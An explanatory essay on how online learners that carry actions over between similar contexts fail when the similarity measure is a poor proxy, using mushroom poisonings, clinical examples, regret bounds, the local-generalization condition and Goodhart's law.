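# Similarity as a proxy in learned decision rules, and how online learners recover from its errors

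## Contexts, actions and proxies: the background

A learned decision rule chooses actions based on past results. Because exactly the same situation almost never recurs, the rule has to identify earlier situations that resemble the present one and repeat what worked in them. Foragers, doctors and machine-learning systems all work this way much of the time, usually with good results. The method fails when two situations look alike but what worked in the first does not work in the second.

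During the rainy winter of 2025–26, a family in Salinas, California, picked wild mushrooms that looked like the ones the parents used to forage in their native Oaxaca, in southern Mexico. "We thought it was safe," the mother, Laura Marcelino, said in an interview retold in The Independent's *4 people have died from eating death cap mushrooms*. She spent five days in hospital, and her husband needed a liver transplant. The Los Angeles Times' *California mushroom poisonings are on the rise* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a 60-year-old man died after eating mushrooms from a park in Contra Costa County. Officials' preliminary account was that he may have mistaken them for a variety that is edible in his home country. KQED's *Foraging for Mushrooms?* (2026) reports that about 50 people in California fell ill from foraged mushrooms that season and four of them died. A normal year has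 about five poisonings.

In the Salinas case, the context x is everything the learner observes before it chooses, namely the mushroom's colour and shape, the season, and the county where it grew. Many papers call the context the input or the state. An action a is one of the available options, here eating the mushroom or leaving it. The payoff μ(x, a) is how good action a is in context x, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy assigns an action to every context, including contexts the learner has never met. For example, California's health department urged the public that winter to follow the policy "Never eat a wild mushroom".

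The last term is measured distance, the number a learner uses to judge how alike two contexts are, with a smaller number meaning they are more similar. Someone who goes by looks is using a distance that counts colour and shape but gives the county no weight, although the county is part of the context and the family knew which state they were in. The Salinas mushroom was very close to the Oaxacan one by that distance, even though the payoffs of eating them were about as different as they could be. Experts told the press during the outbreak that colour in particular is a poor guide to toxicity.

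### Learning one round at a time

Online learning is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies learning while acting. The more familiar statistical approach has a training phase, in which an algorithm fits a model to a batch of data, and then a separate test phase. Online learning runs the two together, so every choice counts, the early and ignorant ones included. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use a doctor as their running example, and each round t, from 1 up to a horizon T, goes like this:

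1. A context xₜ arrives. The doctor reads the patient's history and vital signs.
2. The learner chooses an action aₜ. The doctor picks a treatment.
3. Feedback arrives, and the learner can revise its policy before the next round.

The theory assumes very little about where the contexts come from. They may be random draws from a fixed population, they may drift, or an adversary may pick them to make the learner perform badly. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) describes a version in which the environment fixes the payoffs at the same moment as the learner chooses, so neither can react to the other within a round.

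Online learning problems differ mostly in step 3, the feedback the learner receives. With full feedback, the learner sees the payoff of every action, including those it didn't take. The doctor sees only the effect of the treatment prescribed, which is called bandit feedback. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that sees no payoffs at all. Its only information comes from asking a mentor, a supervisor who shows the action they would take in the present context.

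### Regret

If an adversary can choose the contexts and payoffs, nobody can promise that a learner will do well in absolute terms. What theorists can sometimes promise is that it will do nearly as well as some reference policy π facing the same contexts. The gap is the regret:

Regret(T) = Σ μ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − Σ μ(xₜ, aₜ), with both sums running over rounds 1 to T.

The first sum is what the reference policy would have earned, and the second is what the learner did earn. Many papers count losses instead of payoffs, which only reverses the order of the subtraction. The term "regret" doesn't refer to a feeling here, and Leonard Savage, the statistician who seems to have proposed the idea in 1951, disliked the name because it suggests one, according to the historical notes in Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019).

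A small invented example makes the sum concrete. Suppose a trainee sorts wild mushrooms for a restaurant, keeping or discarding each one, and an expert then names the species before anybody eats. Keeping an edible mushroom pays 1 and keeping a poisonous one pays 0. Discarding pays 0.6 either way, because the kitchen can use a farmed mushroom instead. The trainee judges similarity by looks alone, and all five mushrooms look the same. The trainee's rule is to keep the first one and after that to take whichever action has the higher total payoff over all the look-alikes so far. (Orabona's book has a strategy of this kind under the name Follow-the-Leader.)

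| Round | Where it grew | Payoff of keeping | Payoff of discarding | Trainee's action | Trainee's payoff | Payoff of "keep if from Oaxaca, discard if from California" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oaxaca | 1 | 0.6 | keep | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Oaxaca | 1 | 0.6 | keep | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | California | 0 | 0.6 | keep | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | California | 0 | 0.6 | keep | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | California | 0 | 0.6 | discard | 0.6 | 0.6 |
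| Total | | 2 | 3 | | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The rule still favours keeping in round 4, even though the trainee has just seen a poisonous mushroom, because the totals going into that round are 2 for keeping and 1.8 for discarding. Discarding has the higher total, 2.4 to 2, only after the second poisonous mushroom.

The trainee's regret is 3.8 − 2.6 = 1.2, or 0.24 per round, against the policy in the last column. It is 3 − 2.6 = 0.4 against "always discard" and negative against "always keep", because the trainee did better than that policy. So a regret figure means little unless the reader knows the reference policy. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses the best single action in hindsight, which in this table is discarding. Foster and Rakhlin use the best member of a class of predictors, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell use the mentor.

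Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round goes to zero as T grows. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) interprets this to mean that the learner does, on average, almost as well as the best fixed model. An algorithm with this property is called "no-regret", which is slightly misleading because its total regret may keep rising forever.

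Orabona opens with a guessing game that shows how slowly regret can grow. In each round an adversary hides a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared error. The player guesses the average of the numbers revealed so far. Whatever numbers the adversary picks, the regret against the best single guess is at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds. This bound is about 22 after a hundred rounds, or 0.22 per round, and about 59 after a million, or 0.00006 per round. It holds even if future numbers don't resemble past ones, because one more number cannot move a long average very far, so the best guess so far is close to the best guess one round later.

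Two limits on this kind of guarantee matter for what follows, and the mushroom example shows both of them.

Suppose the sorting goes on for years, with half of the mushrooms coming from each place in random order. A trainee who cannot tell the places apart can average no better than 0.6 in the long run, the same as discarding everything. The policy that uses the place averages 0.8. So the trainee can have sublinear regret against every fixed action and still average 0.2 less per round than that policy for as long as the sorting lasts. More practice does not help, because the trainee's measure of similarity does not distinguish between the places.

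The other limit concerns how much harm a single error can do. Sublinear regret allows any number of mistakes as long as they become rare enough, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that this assumes no mistake is catastrophic. An expert checks the trainee's basket before anything is cooked. The family in Salinas had no such protection, and later good meals do not make up for a ruined liver.

### Goodhart's law and two kinds of proxy

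A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the one that matters. The best-known warning about proxies comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The usual modern version is looser and broader, and says that a proxy stops being a good one when it becomes the target of optimisation. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on a web forum where people discuss AI alignment, illustrates this with a story about a Soviet shoe factory. In the story, the number of shoes made is a reasonable sign of productivity until the managers have to meet a quota, and the factory then makes large numbers of tiny, useless shoes.

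Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who cares about a goal G(s), which gives each state of the world s a value, but has to act on a metric M(s) instead, for instance by allowing only states where M is above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between M and G, and the paper distinguishes four ways this can happen. In machine learning, M is typically a reward or score that training tries to increase, and the gap between M and G matters more as training optimises M harder.

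In the mushroom case, the proxy was instead the measure of similarity. The parents' record of payoffs from Oaxaca was, as far as anyone can tell, correct, since they had eaten those mushrooms and been fine. Their error was to treat the new mushrooms as equally safe to eat because they looked like the ones from Oaxaca.

A reward proxy gives a number to one state or outcome, whereas a similarity proxy gives a number to a pair of contexts. The similarity proxy stands in for the transfer loss, which is the payoff lost in one context by taking the action that was right in the other. For the restaurant, carrying "keep" from an Oaxacan mushroom to a Californian one loses 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, and carrying "discard" the other way loses 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, yet the trainee's measured distance is zero in both directions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give a medical example of the same problem in *Safe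 Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry much the same cancer risk, so a distance based on size rightly puts them close together. If the risk jumped for every spot over 3 mm, that distance would be badly wrong about this pair. Their theory rules out such cases by assuming local generalization, meaning that contexts a small distance apart have a small transfer loss.

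A similarity proxy can fail without anyone gaming it, because an unfamiliar context can arise in which similarity no longer indicates what it did before. Some selection is still involved, since a rule that copies its nearest remembered case picks the one with the smallest measured distance.

Better payoff records don't fix this, and they can make it worse. Suppose the trainee had correctly sorted twenty Oaxacan mushrooms, and accurately recorded every payoff, before the first Californian one arrived. Keeping would then lead by 20 × 0.4 = 8 points, and each poisonous mushroom would cut the lead by 0.6. The trainee would keep fourteen poisonous mushrooms before switching actions, whereas the trainee in the table kept two.

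The two kinds of failure can also occur together, as they seem to have done in Salinas. The day after the first meal, Marcelino's husband was dizzy and tired but she felt fine, and they ate the mushrooms again in a soup. The problem was now how they judged the payoff, since the second meal really was similar to the first. How a person feels the next morning is a weak proxy for what a mushroom has done to the liver, because early symptoms can fade within a day while fatal damage develops over two or three.

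Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, worry about this because a system can do well in the contexts it learned from and badly in others. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists this among the ways alignment can fail: a model can score well on its training loss "yet act unsafely in a different setting". Training data determine behaviour only in the narrow range of contexts they contain, and infinitely many functions agree on those contexts but differ on others. In the first two rows of the table, for example, "Keep every mushroom that looks like this" and "keep it if it comes from Oaxaca" both give the right answer every time, so those rows provide no reason to prefer either rule. The rule a system learns depends on what AISI calls its inductive biases, the preferences that come from its architecture,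 its optimiser and the rest of its training set-up. One such preference is a tendency to treat some contexts as alike and others as different, and often nobody chose it deliberately.

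## When carrying an action over is justified

Treating two contexts as alike does no harm if the action that works in one also works, or nearly works, in the other. Plaut and colleagues turn this condition into an inequality, the formal version of local generalization. For every pair of contexts x and x′,

|μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

Here πᵐ is the mentor's policy. Suppose the expert at the restaurant is the mentor. The terms then read as follows:

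- x is the context the learner faces now, say a Californian mushroom, and x′ is another context, say an Oaxacan mushroom the learner has already seen the expert handle.
- μ(x, πᵐ(x)) is the payoff of doing what the expert would do with the mushroom now on the table. The expert would discard it, which pays 0.6.
- μ(x, πᵐ(x′)) is the payoff, still for the mushroom on the table, of doing what the expert did with the other one. The expert kept that one, and keeping this one pays 0.
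- distance(x, x′) is the measured distance. Plaut and colleagues write each context as a list of numbers and take the ordinary straight-line distance between the lists, though they note that other distances would serve.
- L is a positive constant, the same for every pair of contexts, that converts distance into payoff.

The left side without its absolute-value bars is the transfer loss from x′ to x:

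transfer loss = μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x′)).

For these two mushrooms, the loss is 0.6 in this direction and 0.4 in the other. Distance is the same in both directions, so L times the distance must be at least the larger loss. A trainee who goes by looks measures a distance of zero, so L times the distance is zero for every L and the inequality fails. If the trainee also took account of place and measured a distance of 0.3, L = 2 would be just large enough, since 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

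The size of L can be interpreted only relative to the units of distance, because doubling every distance halves the L that is needed. No transfer can lose more than 1, so the inequality is uninformative for contexts at least 1/L apart. With L = 2, for example, it limits only transfers between contexts less than 0.5 apart. If there are finitely many contexts and no two are at distance zero, a large enough L always satisfies the inequality, because it allows any possible loss.

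### The comparison with Lipschitz continuity

Mathematicians have a more familiar condition of this kind, Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the payoff of a fixed action can change. For every action a and every pair of contexts,

|μ(x, a) − μ(x′, a)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

Lipschitz continuity compares one action in two contexts, whereas local generalization compares two actions in one context. If the mentor is optimal, meaning that the mentor always takes an action with the highest payoff, Lipschitz continuity with constant L implies local generalization with constant 2L. Plaut and colleagues prove this in three lines. Write d for the distance between x and x′:

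1. μ(x, πᵐ(x′)) ≥ μ(x′, πᵐ(x′)) − L·d. The action stays the same and the context changes from x to x′, so Lipschitz continuity applies.
2. μ(x′, πᵐ(x′)) ≥ μ(x′, πᵐ(x)). The mentor is optimal in x′, so no other action does better there, including the one the mentor would take in x.
3. μ(x′, πᵐ(x)) ≥ μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − L·d. The action again stays the same while the context changes back to x.

Together these lines give μ(x, πᵐ(x′)) ≥ μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − 2L·d, so the transfer loss is at most 2L·d. It cannot be negative, because the mentor is also optimal in x.

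An invented medical case shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. The context is the severity of an illness, a number x from 0 to 1. Surgery has a payoff of x and rest has a payoff of 1 − x, so both payoffs are Lipschitz with L = 1. An optimal doctor operates when x is above 0.5, prescribes rest when it is below, and may do either at exactly 0.5. Suppose the doctor chose rest at 0.5, and a learner carries that choice over to a patient at 0.7. Rest has a payoff of 0.3 for this patient, while surgery would have had a payoff of 0.7. The loss is 0.4, twice the distance of 0.2, because the payoff of surgery rose by 0.2 over that distance and the payoff of rest fell by 0.2.

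The 2L bound can fail if the doctor is erratic instead of optimal, even when the payoffs are the same as before and still Lipschitz. Suppose the doctor operates at severity 0.90 but prescribes rest at 0.91. A learner who carries rest from 0.91 to 0.90 gets 0.10 instead of 0.90, a loss of 0.80, while the bound would allow only 0.02 over that distance of 0.01. The proof fails at line 2, which requires the doctor's choice at 0.91 to pay at least as much as surgery, because rest pays 0.09 there and surgery pays 0.91.

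Carrying surgery the other way, from 0.90 to 0.91, leaves the learner 0.82 better off than the doctor. Local generalization rules this out too because it uses the absolute value of the difference, even though a difference in the learner's favor is not a problem.

A mentor can be consistent but bad. A doctor who prescribes rest to every patient satisfies local generalization perfectly, because any action the learner carries over is the one the doctor would have taken. The learner then does exactly as well as the doctor, and both do terribly on severe cases. Transfer loss therefore measures loss relative to the right action only if the mentor's action is right.

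The implication does not run in reverse, even with an optimal mentor. Add a third treatment whose payoff jumps erratically between 0 and 0.4 as severity changes. Surgery or rest always pays at least 0.5, so an optimal doctor never uses it and no learner ever carries it over. Local generalization survives although Lipschitz continuity fails. (One sentence in the main text of the 2024 paper has the implication backwards. The proof in its appendix and the later paper by Plaut and colleagues both have it in the direction given here.)

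### The nearest-neighbour rule

Under local generalization, a learner can store every context in which the mentor has shown an action and, when a new context arrives, repeat the action from the nearest stored one. If L = 2 and the nearest stored context is 0.05 away, the learner loses at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 of payoff compared with asking the mentor again. If the nearest stored context is 0.4 away, the bound is 0.8, and asking is probably the better choice.

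In the algorithm that Plaut and colleagues propose, a separate learning procedure first suggests an action for the new context. The algorithm then finds the nearest stored context in which the mentor took that action, and asks for help if the distance to it exceeds a threshold. The mentor may have acted differently in the nearest stored context overall. Suppose the procedure suggests keeping a mushroom, and the nearest mushroom the expert kept is 0.05 away. With a threshold of 0.05, the algorithm keeps the new mushroom even though one the expert discarded is only 0.01 away.

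Carrying an action over is reasonable if local generalization holds, although it may look reckless. With L = 2, keeping is within 0.1 of the mentor's payoff and discarding is within 0.02 of it, so the payoffs of the two actions differ by at most 0.12. Local generalization implies that when the mentor chooses different actions in neighbouring contexts, the choice between them matters little. This fails for edible and deadly mushrooms that look alike, because the choice between keeping and discarding them matters a great deal.

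Plaut and colleagues also give a version for contexts that lie on a line. It divides the line into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each interval, and repeats the answer for other contexts there. Each repetition loses at most L times the interval's length. These small losses add up, so the algorithm splits an interval in half after enough rounds have used it, and asks again.

None of these algorithms requires the value of L, but without it the strength of the guarantee cannot be calculated. A threshold of 0.05 limits the loss to 0.1 if L is 2, but gives no protection if L is 20. The theory addresses this by setting smaller thresholds for longer horizons, so that L times the threshold eventually becomes small for any fixed L.

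### Older accounts of choice by similarity

Psychologists and economists had theories of this kind of choice long before. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, studied how likely an animal or person is to carry a response from one stimulus to another. He found that this probability falls off roughly exponentially with distance:

g(d) = e^(−k·d), for some constant k.

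If half of the responses carry over at distance 1, a quarter do at distance 2 and an eighth at distance 3.

Distance here is based on how often people confuse stimuli, not on physical measurements. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024) explain in *Unifying Principles of Generalization* that Shepard recorded how often people respond to one stimulus as if it were another, then mapped the stimuli so that those often confused were close together. Although the map comes from the same sort of behaviour that the law describes, the law is not merely circular, because nothing guarantees in advance that one simple curve will fit so many kinds of stimuli. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* provides a more independent check, because the researchers derived their scales from theory. The bees' responses at different distances and directions from a landmark followed the law.

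Shepard's explanation for the curve bears more directly on whether carrying an action over is justified. He assumed that each important kind of thing, such as edible fruit, occupies a region of the map, and that the learner doesn't know how far the region extends. A new stimulus close to a known good one is probably in the same region, and a distant one probably isn't. If g(d) is the chance that both contexts are in the same region, and carrying an action over is harmless there, the expected transfer loss is at most 1 − g(d), or 1 − e^(−k·d). This is never more than k·d, so Shepard's assumptions give a bound of the same form as local generalization, with k in place of L.

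Shepard's bound holds on average over all the regions that might exist, while Plaut and colleagues need theirs to hold for every pair of contexts. Shepard's bound therefore permits a large loss across a sharp edge, as long as such an edge is unlikely to fall between two nearby contexts. A forager whose judgement is good on average can still misjudge a mushroom that lies just over the edge.

Shepard's original theory covers only generalization from one known stimulus to a new one. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, by Tenenbaum and Griffiths, extends it to several examples by weighing all the regions that could contain them. Smaller regions get more weight, because the observed examples are more probable if the true region is small. If "edible anywhere" is a region twice as large as "edible in Oaxaca", each new Oaxacan example doubles the odds in favour of the smaller region,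 and twenty examples multiply them by about a million. More experience can therefore make a learner *less* willing to carry an action over. But the calculation assumes that the examples are random draws from the true region. A family that had foraged only in Oaxaca would have seen only Oaxacan mushrooms whichever region was the true one, so its examples would not favour the smaller region.

In economics, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, describe a decision-maker who evaluates an action by adding up its past results, each weighted by the similarity of the old case to the present problem:

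U(a) = Σ s(x, xᵢ) · uᵢ, summing over the past cases i in which the decision-maker took action a.

Here s is a similarity score (higher means more alike), and uᵢ is the utility of the result. In their 1992 working paper of the same title, they stress that the theory, unlike standard expected utility theory, needs no probabilities and no list of possible states of the world. Each action has its own history, and an action the decision-maker has never tried scores zero.

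That zero can determine whether a learner stops repeating a mistake. Take the trainee from the earlier table, who gives all five mushrooms a similarity of 1. If the trainee counts raw payoffs, keeping has a score of 2 after the two Oaxacan mushrooms. Each poisonous mushroom adds 0, and discarding stays at 0 because it is untried, so the trainee keeps poisonous mushrooms forever. If the trainee instead measures payoffs from an aspiration level of 0.6, a good mushroom scores +0.4 and a poisonous one −0.6. The score for keeping then goes from 0.8 to 0.2 to −0.4, which is below the 0 for discarding, so the trainee switches after two poisonous mushrooms, as in the table.

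The similarity scores matter as much. After twenty Oaxacan successes, a trainee who ignores location keeps fourteen poisonous mushrooms before switching. If an Oaxacan mushroom has a similarity of only 0.2 to a Californian one, the twenty successes contribute 20 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.6, and the trainee switches after three poisonous mushrooms. A nearest-neighbour learner using the same similarity scores would switch after one, as soon as the expert had shown it what to do with a Californian mushroom.

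Adding up many cases helps when results are noisy, because one lucky outcome then has little effect on the total. But local generalization only limits the loss from copying one nearby action. It gives no guarantee for a sum, in which many distant successes can outweigh a nearby failure.

### Goodman's objection and a reply

All of these accounts take a measure of similarity as given. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that there is no such thing as similarity in general. Sharing some property cannot be what makes two things similar, because any two things share one, and if they had to share every property, no two things would be similar.

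Goodman argues that counting shared properties, which seems a natural compromise, fails because any two things share the same number of them. If a property is the class of things that have it, and the world contains n things, then a class that contains two particular things can include or leave out each of the other n − 2. Every pair therefore shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Among the restaurant's five mushrooms, two from Oaxaca share 8 of the 31 possible properties, and so do one from Oaxaca and one from California.

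Goodman agrees that some properties matter more than others, but says that their importance changes with the situation and the person. At an airport check-in desk, a pilot cares about the weight of the bags, a passenger about who owns them and where they are going, and an onlooker about their shape and colour. Each would group the same bags differently. He also argues that once we specify the relevant property, the word "similar" adds nothing, because calling two bags similar in weight only means that they have the same weight.

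Goodman applies the same argument to prediction. Any new data point will lie on some curve that also passes through all the old ones, so the future will resemble the past *whatever happens*, and the open question is how. He suspected that people learn what counts as similar from making predictions, rather than basing their predictions on a prior sense of similarity.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that similarity alone can justify carrying an action over. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept much of the criticism but deny that it makes similarity empty. Their thesis is that the process of comparing two things itself settles the respects in which people compare them, and does so systematically. Much of their evidence concerns the effects of context and task:

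- People rate a snake and a raccoon as much more alike when the context is pets than when they have no context.
- Small children asked to "find another one" of an unfamiliar object go by shape, size and texture. When the experimenter gives the object a made-up name and asks for another "wug", they rely more on shape.
- Physics novices group problems by surface features, and experts group them by the underlying principles.

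The reply succeeds as psychology, because similarity can help to explain what people do if researchers can predict which respects they will use. Wu and colleagues describe later theories that model how people build such measures for a particular context. The reply is weaker for a decision rule, because people can be predictably wrong. Most people would group mushrooms by colour and shape, and a psychologist could predict this, but that would not make the grouping a reliable guide to which mushrooms are poisonous. To justify carrying an action over, we have to show that the chosen respects keep transfer loss low, and agreement among people cannot show that.

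### A claim about a measure and a task

Another of Goodman's examples fits the inequality well. Three glasses hold water, hydrochloric acid, and water with a drop of red dye. The plain water is like the acid in colour, but to a thirsty person it is like the dyed water.

Suppose one task is to decide whether to drink from a glass, and another is whether to use it in a photograph that needs a clear liquid. In both tasks, using the right glass scores 1, using the wrong glass scores 0, and leaving a glass alone scores 0.5. One distance measure compares colour, and puts the water and the acid at distance 0 from each other and the dyed water at distance 1 from both. The other compares chemistry, ignoring the trace of dye, and puts the two glasses of water at distance 0 from each other and the acid at distance 1 from both. The table gives the smallest L for which local generalization holds with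 an optimal mentor.

| Task | Distance by colour | Distance by chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking | no L works | 0.5 |
| Photographing | 0.5 | no L works |

The glasses are the same in every cell, and which measure is better depends on the task. Medin and colleagues give the example of a model that forms the past tense of English verbs. It can succeed if it generalizes from verbs that sound alike, but it will probably fail if it generalizes from verbs with similar meanings. "Ring" becomes "rang" on the pattern of "sing", while "chant", which is closer to "sing" in meaning, becomes "chanted".

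A learner could include every feature to avoid the choice, but it would then have to ask about more cases. Adding the colour distance to the chemical distance satisfies the inequality in both tasks with L = 0.5. However, the water and the dyed water are now 1 apart, so a thirsty learner has to ask about the dyed water even though the answer is the same. The number of stored cases needed rises steeply with the number of features. To have one in every cell of width 0.1, a learner needs 10 cases for one feature that runs from 0 to 1, 100 for two such features, and ten billion for ten.

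Plaut and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that a context can be encoded in any way, and that a learner doesn't need the encoding, only the distance from the present context to the nearest relevant stored one. They also prove that safe learning with few questions is impossible if nothing like local generalization holds. Needing only distances makes the learner's job easier, though they concede it is still "far from trivial". But those distances must come from an encoding that satisfies the inequality for the payoffs at stake. If they are based only on colour, the acid will seem familiar, and a learner that relies on them will drink it.

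## How a similarity measure fails as a proxy

In their X-ray example, Plaut and colleagues use one feature, the size of a spot, and assume that the spots are alike in density, location and so on. Adding texture as a second feature is enough to show most of the ways a measured distance can mislead.

Suppose a clinic can either wait and scan a spot again later or take a tissue sample (a biopsy). For a smooth spot, waiting has a reward of 0.9 and a biopsy has a reward of 0.7, because the procedure is unpleasant and seldom finds anything. For an irregular spot, waiting has a reward of 0.2 and a biopsy still has a reward of 0.7. These rewards are invented, and for now they don't depend on size. The clinic's rule, however, measures distance by size alone, in millimetres, and copies the action from the nearest stored case. The only stored case is a smooth 3.0 mm spot for which the radiologist said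 "wait". Two new patients arrive.

| New spot | Measured distance | Right action | Loss from copying "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, 3.0 mm | 0 | biopsy | 0.5 |
| Smooth, 3.1 mm | 0.1 | wait | 0 |

If the clinic consults the radiologist whenever the distance exceeds 0.05, it asks about the smooth spot, where copying would have been fine, and copies "wait" for the irregular spot without asking. Lowering the threshold does not help the patient with the irregular spot, because a distance of zero never exceeds it. If the clinic treats a small distance as confidence, it will be most confident about this patient, whom it will harm by copying "wait".

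### How large L would have to be

The size of the constant L that local generalization would need is a good way to tell the failures apart.

When the similarity measure omits a relevant feature, no value of L works, as with the look-alike mushrooms. The two 3.0 mm spots are at distance 0, yet copying the decision from one to the other loses 0.5.

A sudden drop in payoff between similar cases requires a large L. Suppose texture no longer matters, but waiting pays 0.9 for spots up to 3.00 mm and 0.2 from 3.01 mm upwards. The radiologist waits at 3.00 and takes a biopsy at 3.01. Copying "wait" across that gap loses 0.5 over a distance of 0.01, so L has to be at least 50. If the payoff of waiting instead fell by 0.02 per millimetre over a range of 30 mm, L = 0.02 would be enough, and three well-placed stored cases would keep every loss to 0.1 or less. With L = 50, the same guarantee needs a stored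 case within 0.002 mm of every new one, which takes 7,500 cases. Nearly all of them are unnecessary, since the payoffs are flat everywhere except at 3 mm. But L is one number for the whole range, so a sudden drop at one size means the learner needs equally closely spaced cases at every size.

No clinic measures spots to two thousandths of a millimetre. If this one records sizes to the nearest tenth, 3.00 and 3.01 both become 3.0 and the measured distance between them is zero. The cliff is then an omitted-feature problem, because the records leave out the difference in size. If the change from safe to dangerous is a true jump, with no gap between the last safe size and the first dangerous one, there is no finite L even with perfect measurement.

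Wrong weights also leave L finite, but they can make it much larger. In the example where payoffs depend on texture, if the distance counts the difference between smooth and irregular as only 0.01 mm, the two 3.0 mm spots are 0.01 mm apart and L has to be 50. If that difference counted as 1 mm, L = 0.5 would be enough.

That changes only the scale of one feature, but it matters a great deal in practice. Plaut and colleagues set the threshold for asking at T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of rounds and n the number of features. With two features, this is one over the cube root of T. For the well-weighted measure, the bound on a single copied action falls to 0.1 at a horizon of 125 rounds. The theory also covers the badly weighted measure, but its L is a hundred times larger, so reaching the same bound takes 125 million rounds, which is more spots than any clinic will see.

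The last failure comes from fitting a measure on one population and using it on another. Suppose that at the clinic where the measure was developed, smooth spots are all between 2 and 6 mm and irregular ones are all between 10 and 30 mm. Size works very well there, because the closest pair with different textures is 4 mm apart and L = 0.125 is enough. If a second hospital adopts the measure and sees an irregular spot of 3.0 mm, no L works. L therefore depends on the set of contexts as well as the measure and the payoffs, so a value that holds for one hospital's patients may not hold for another's.

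*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes this pattern for trained models in general. A finite sample can contain misleading correlations, overweight some features and omit others that matter. The trained function tends to go wrong when features that used to occur together no longer do, or when an important feature appears that the sample never contained. The paper's example is a vision model that recognises insects in natural photographs but may miss them on unusual backgrounds, because it has learned to associate insects with foliage. Similarly, the measure stayed the same at the second hospital, but a pair of contexts that the first clinic never had exposed the missing texture.

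### Selection and the four Goodhart variants

The failures described so far need only one stored case. A real rule chooses among many cases, so it selects on measured closeness, much as the regulator that Manheim and Garrabrant describe selects on a metric. The goal here is a low transfer loss.

Their four variants of Goodhart's law all have counterparts in this setting.

In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect metric also selects for the noise in it. If the clinic's measurements contain errors, the case that looks nearest does so partly because its errors make it seem closer than it is.

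In the extremal variant, selection pushes the metric into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits, which changes the link between its readings and storm damage. Suppose the clinic tested its measure on random pairs of past patients with spots anywhere from 0 to 30 mm, and found that a bigger gap in size went with a bigger transfer loss. Random pairs are 10 mm apart on average. But with 100 stored cases, the nearest one is typically about 0.15 mm away, and a gap that small may be only measurement error. The test therefore included few pairs as close as the ones the rule uses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the lesson from Manheim and Garrabrant that people need to validate a proxy under the selection it will guide, because a positive correlation in some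 reference data is not enough.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant into two cases. Wrong weights resemble the first, model insufficiency, in which a simplified model of a relationship is accurate only in the region where someone observed it. A cliff or a new population resembles the second, a change in regime, in which the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary, as the relation between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

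The causal variant occurs when the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. Someone who uses a wind model to site a great many windmills will slow the wind the model described. In the clinic, new software might rescale every spot to a standard size before comparing it. Measured distances would shrink and the radiologist would get fewer questions, but the payoffs would stay the same.

In the adversarial variant, another agent with different goals exploits the metric. For example, a supplier who knew that the restaurant's trainee judges mushrooms by their looks could go through a crate of Californian mushrooms and send only those that look most like the ones the trainee kept last time.

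Manheim and Garrabrant describe an omitted feature as an "ignored additional cause" and don't give it a variant of its own. In this case, the goal depends on several factors and the metric relates to only some of them. They say that the effect under selection depends on how the ignored factor varies. If it varies as the regulator already expected the noise to, it makes the regressional problem worse. Otherwise it produces one of the two extremal problems.

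### The nearest of many noisy distances

The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the clinic has 100 stored cases, all truly at distance 1.0 from the new one. Each measured distance is correct on average but has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.2. The lowest of 100 such errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the nearest case appears to be at 1.0 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, half its true distance.

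If the rule triggers a request for help whenever the nearest case appears more than 0.6 away, it should trigger one every time. The table shows how often it doesn't.

| Stored cases | Nearest appears at | Chance that the rule does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | almost 100% |

As the store fills up, the rule stops asking. From outside, this looks just like a learner that is becoming competent.

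*Iterative Collaborative Filtering for Sparse Matrix Estimation* (2017) analyses nearest-neighbour averaging with estimated distances, and accounts for such errors by adding them to the threshold. If the estimates may be off by up to Δ, a threshold of η guarantees only what a threshold of η + Δ would guarantee with exact distances. In the example, errors of up to 0.4 turn a threshold of 0.6 into one of 1.0. But normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so the Δ needed to cover every stored case slowly increases as more cases are stored.

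*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives the standard large-sample rate, by which the illusory gain from picking the best of N noisy scores grows in proportion to √(2 ln N). For N = 100 this gives 3.0 standard deviations, which overstates the true 2.5, but the formula is right that the gain grows quickly at first and then very slowly.

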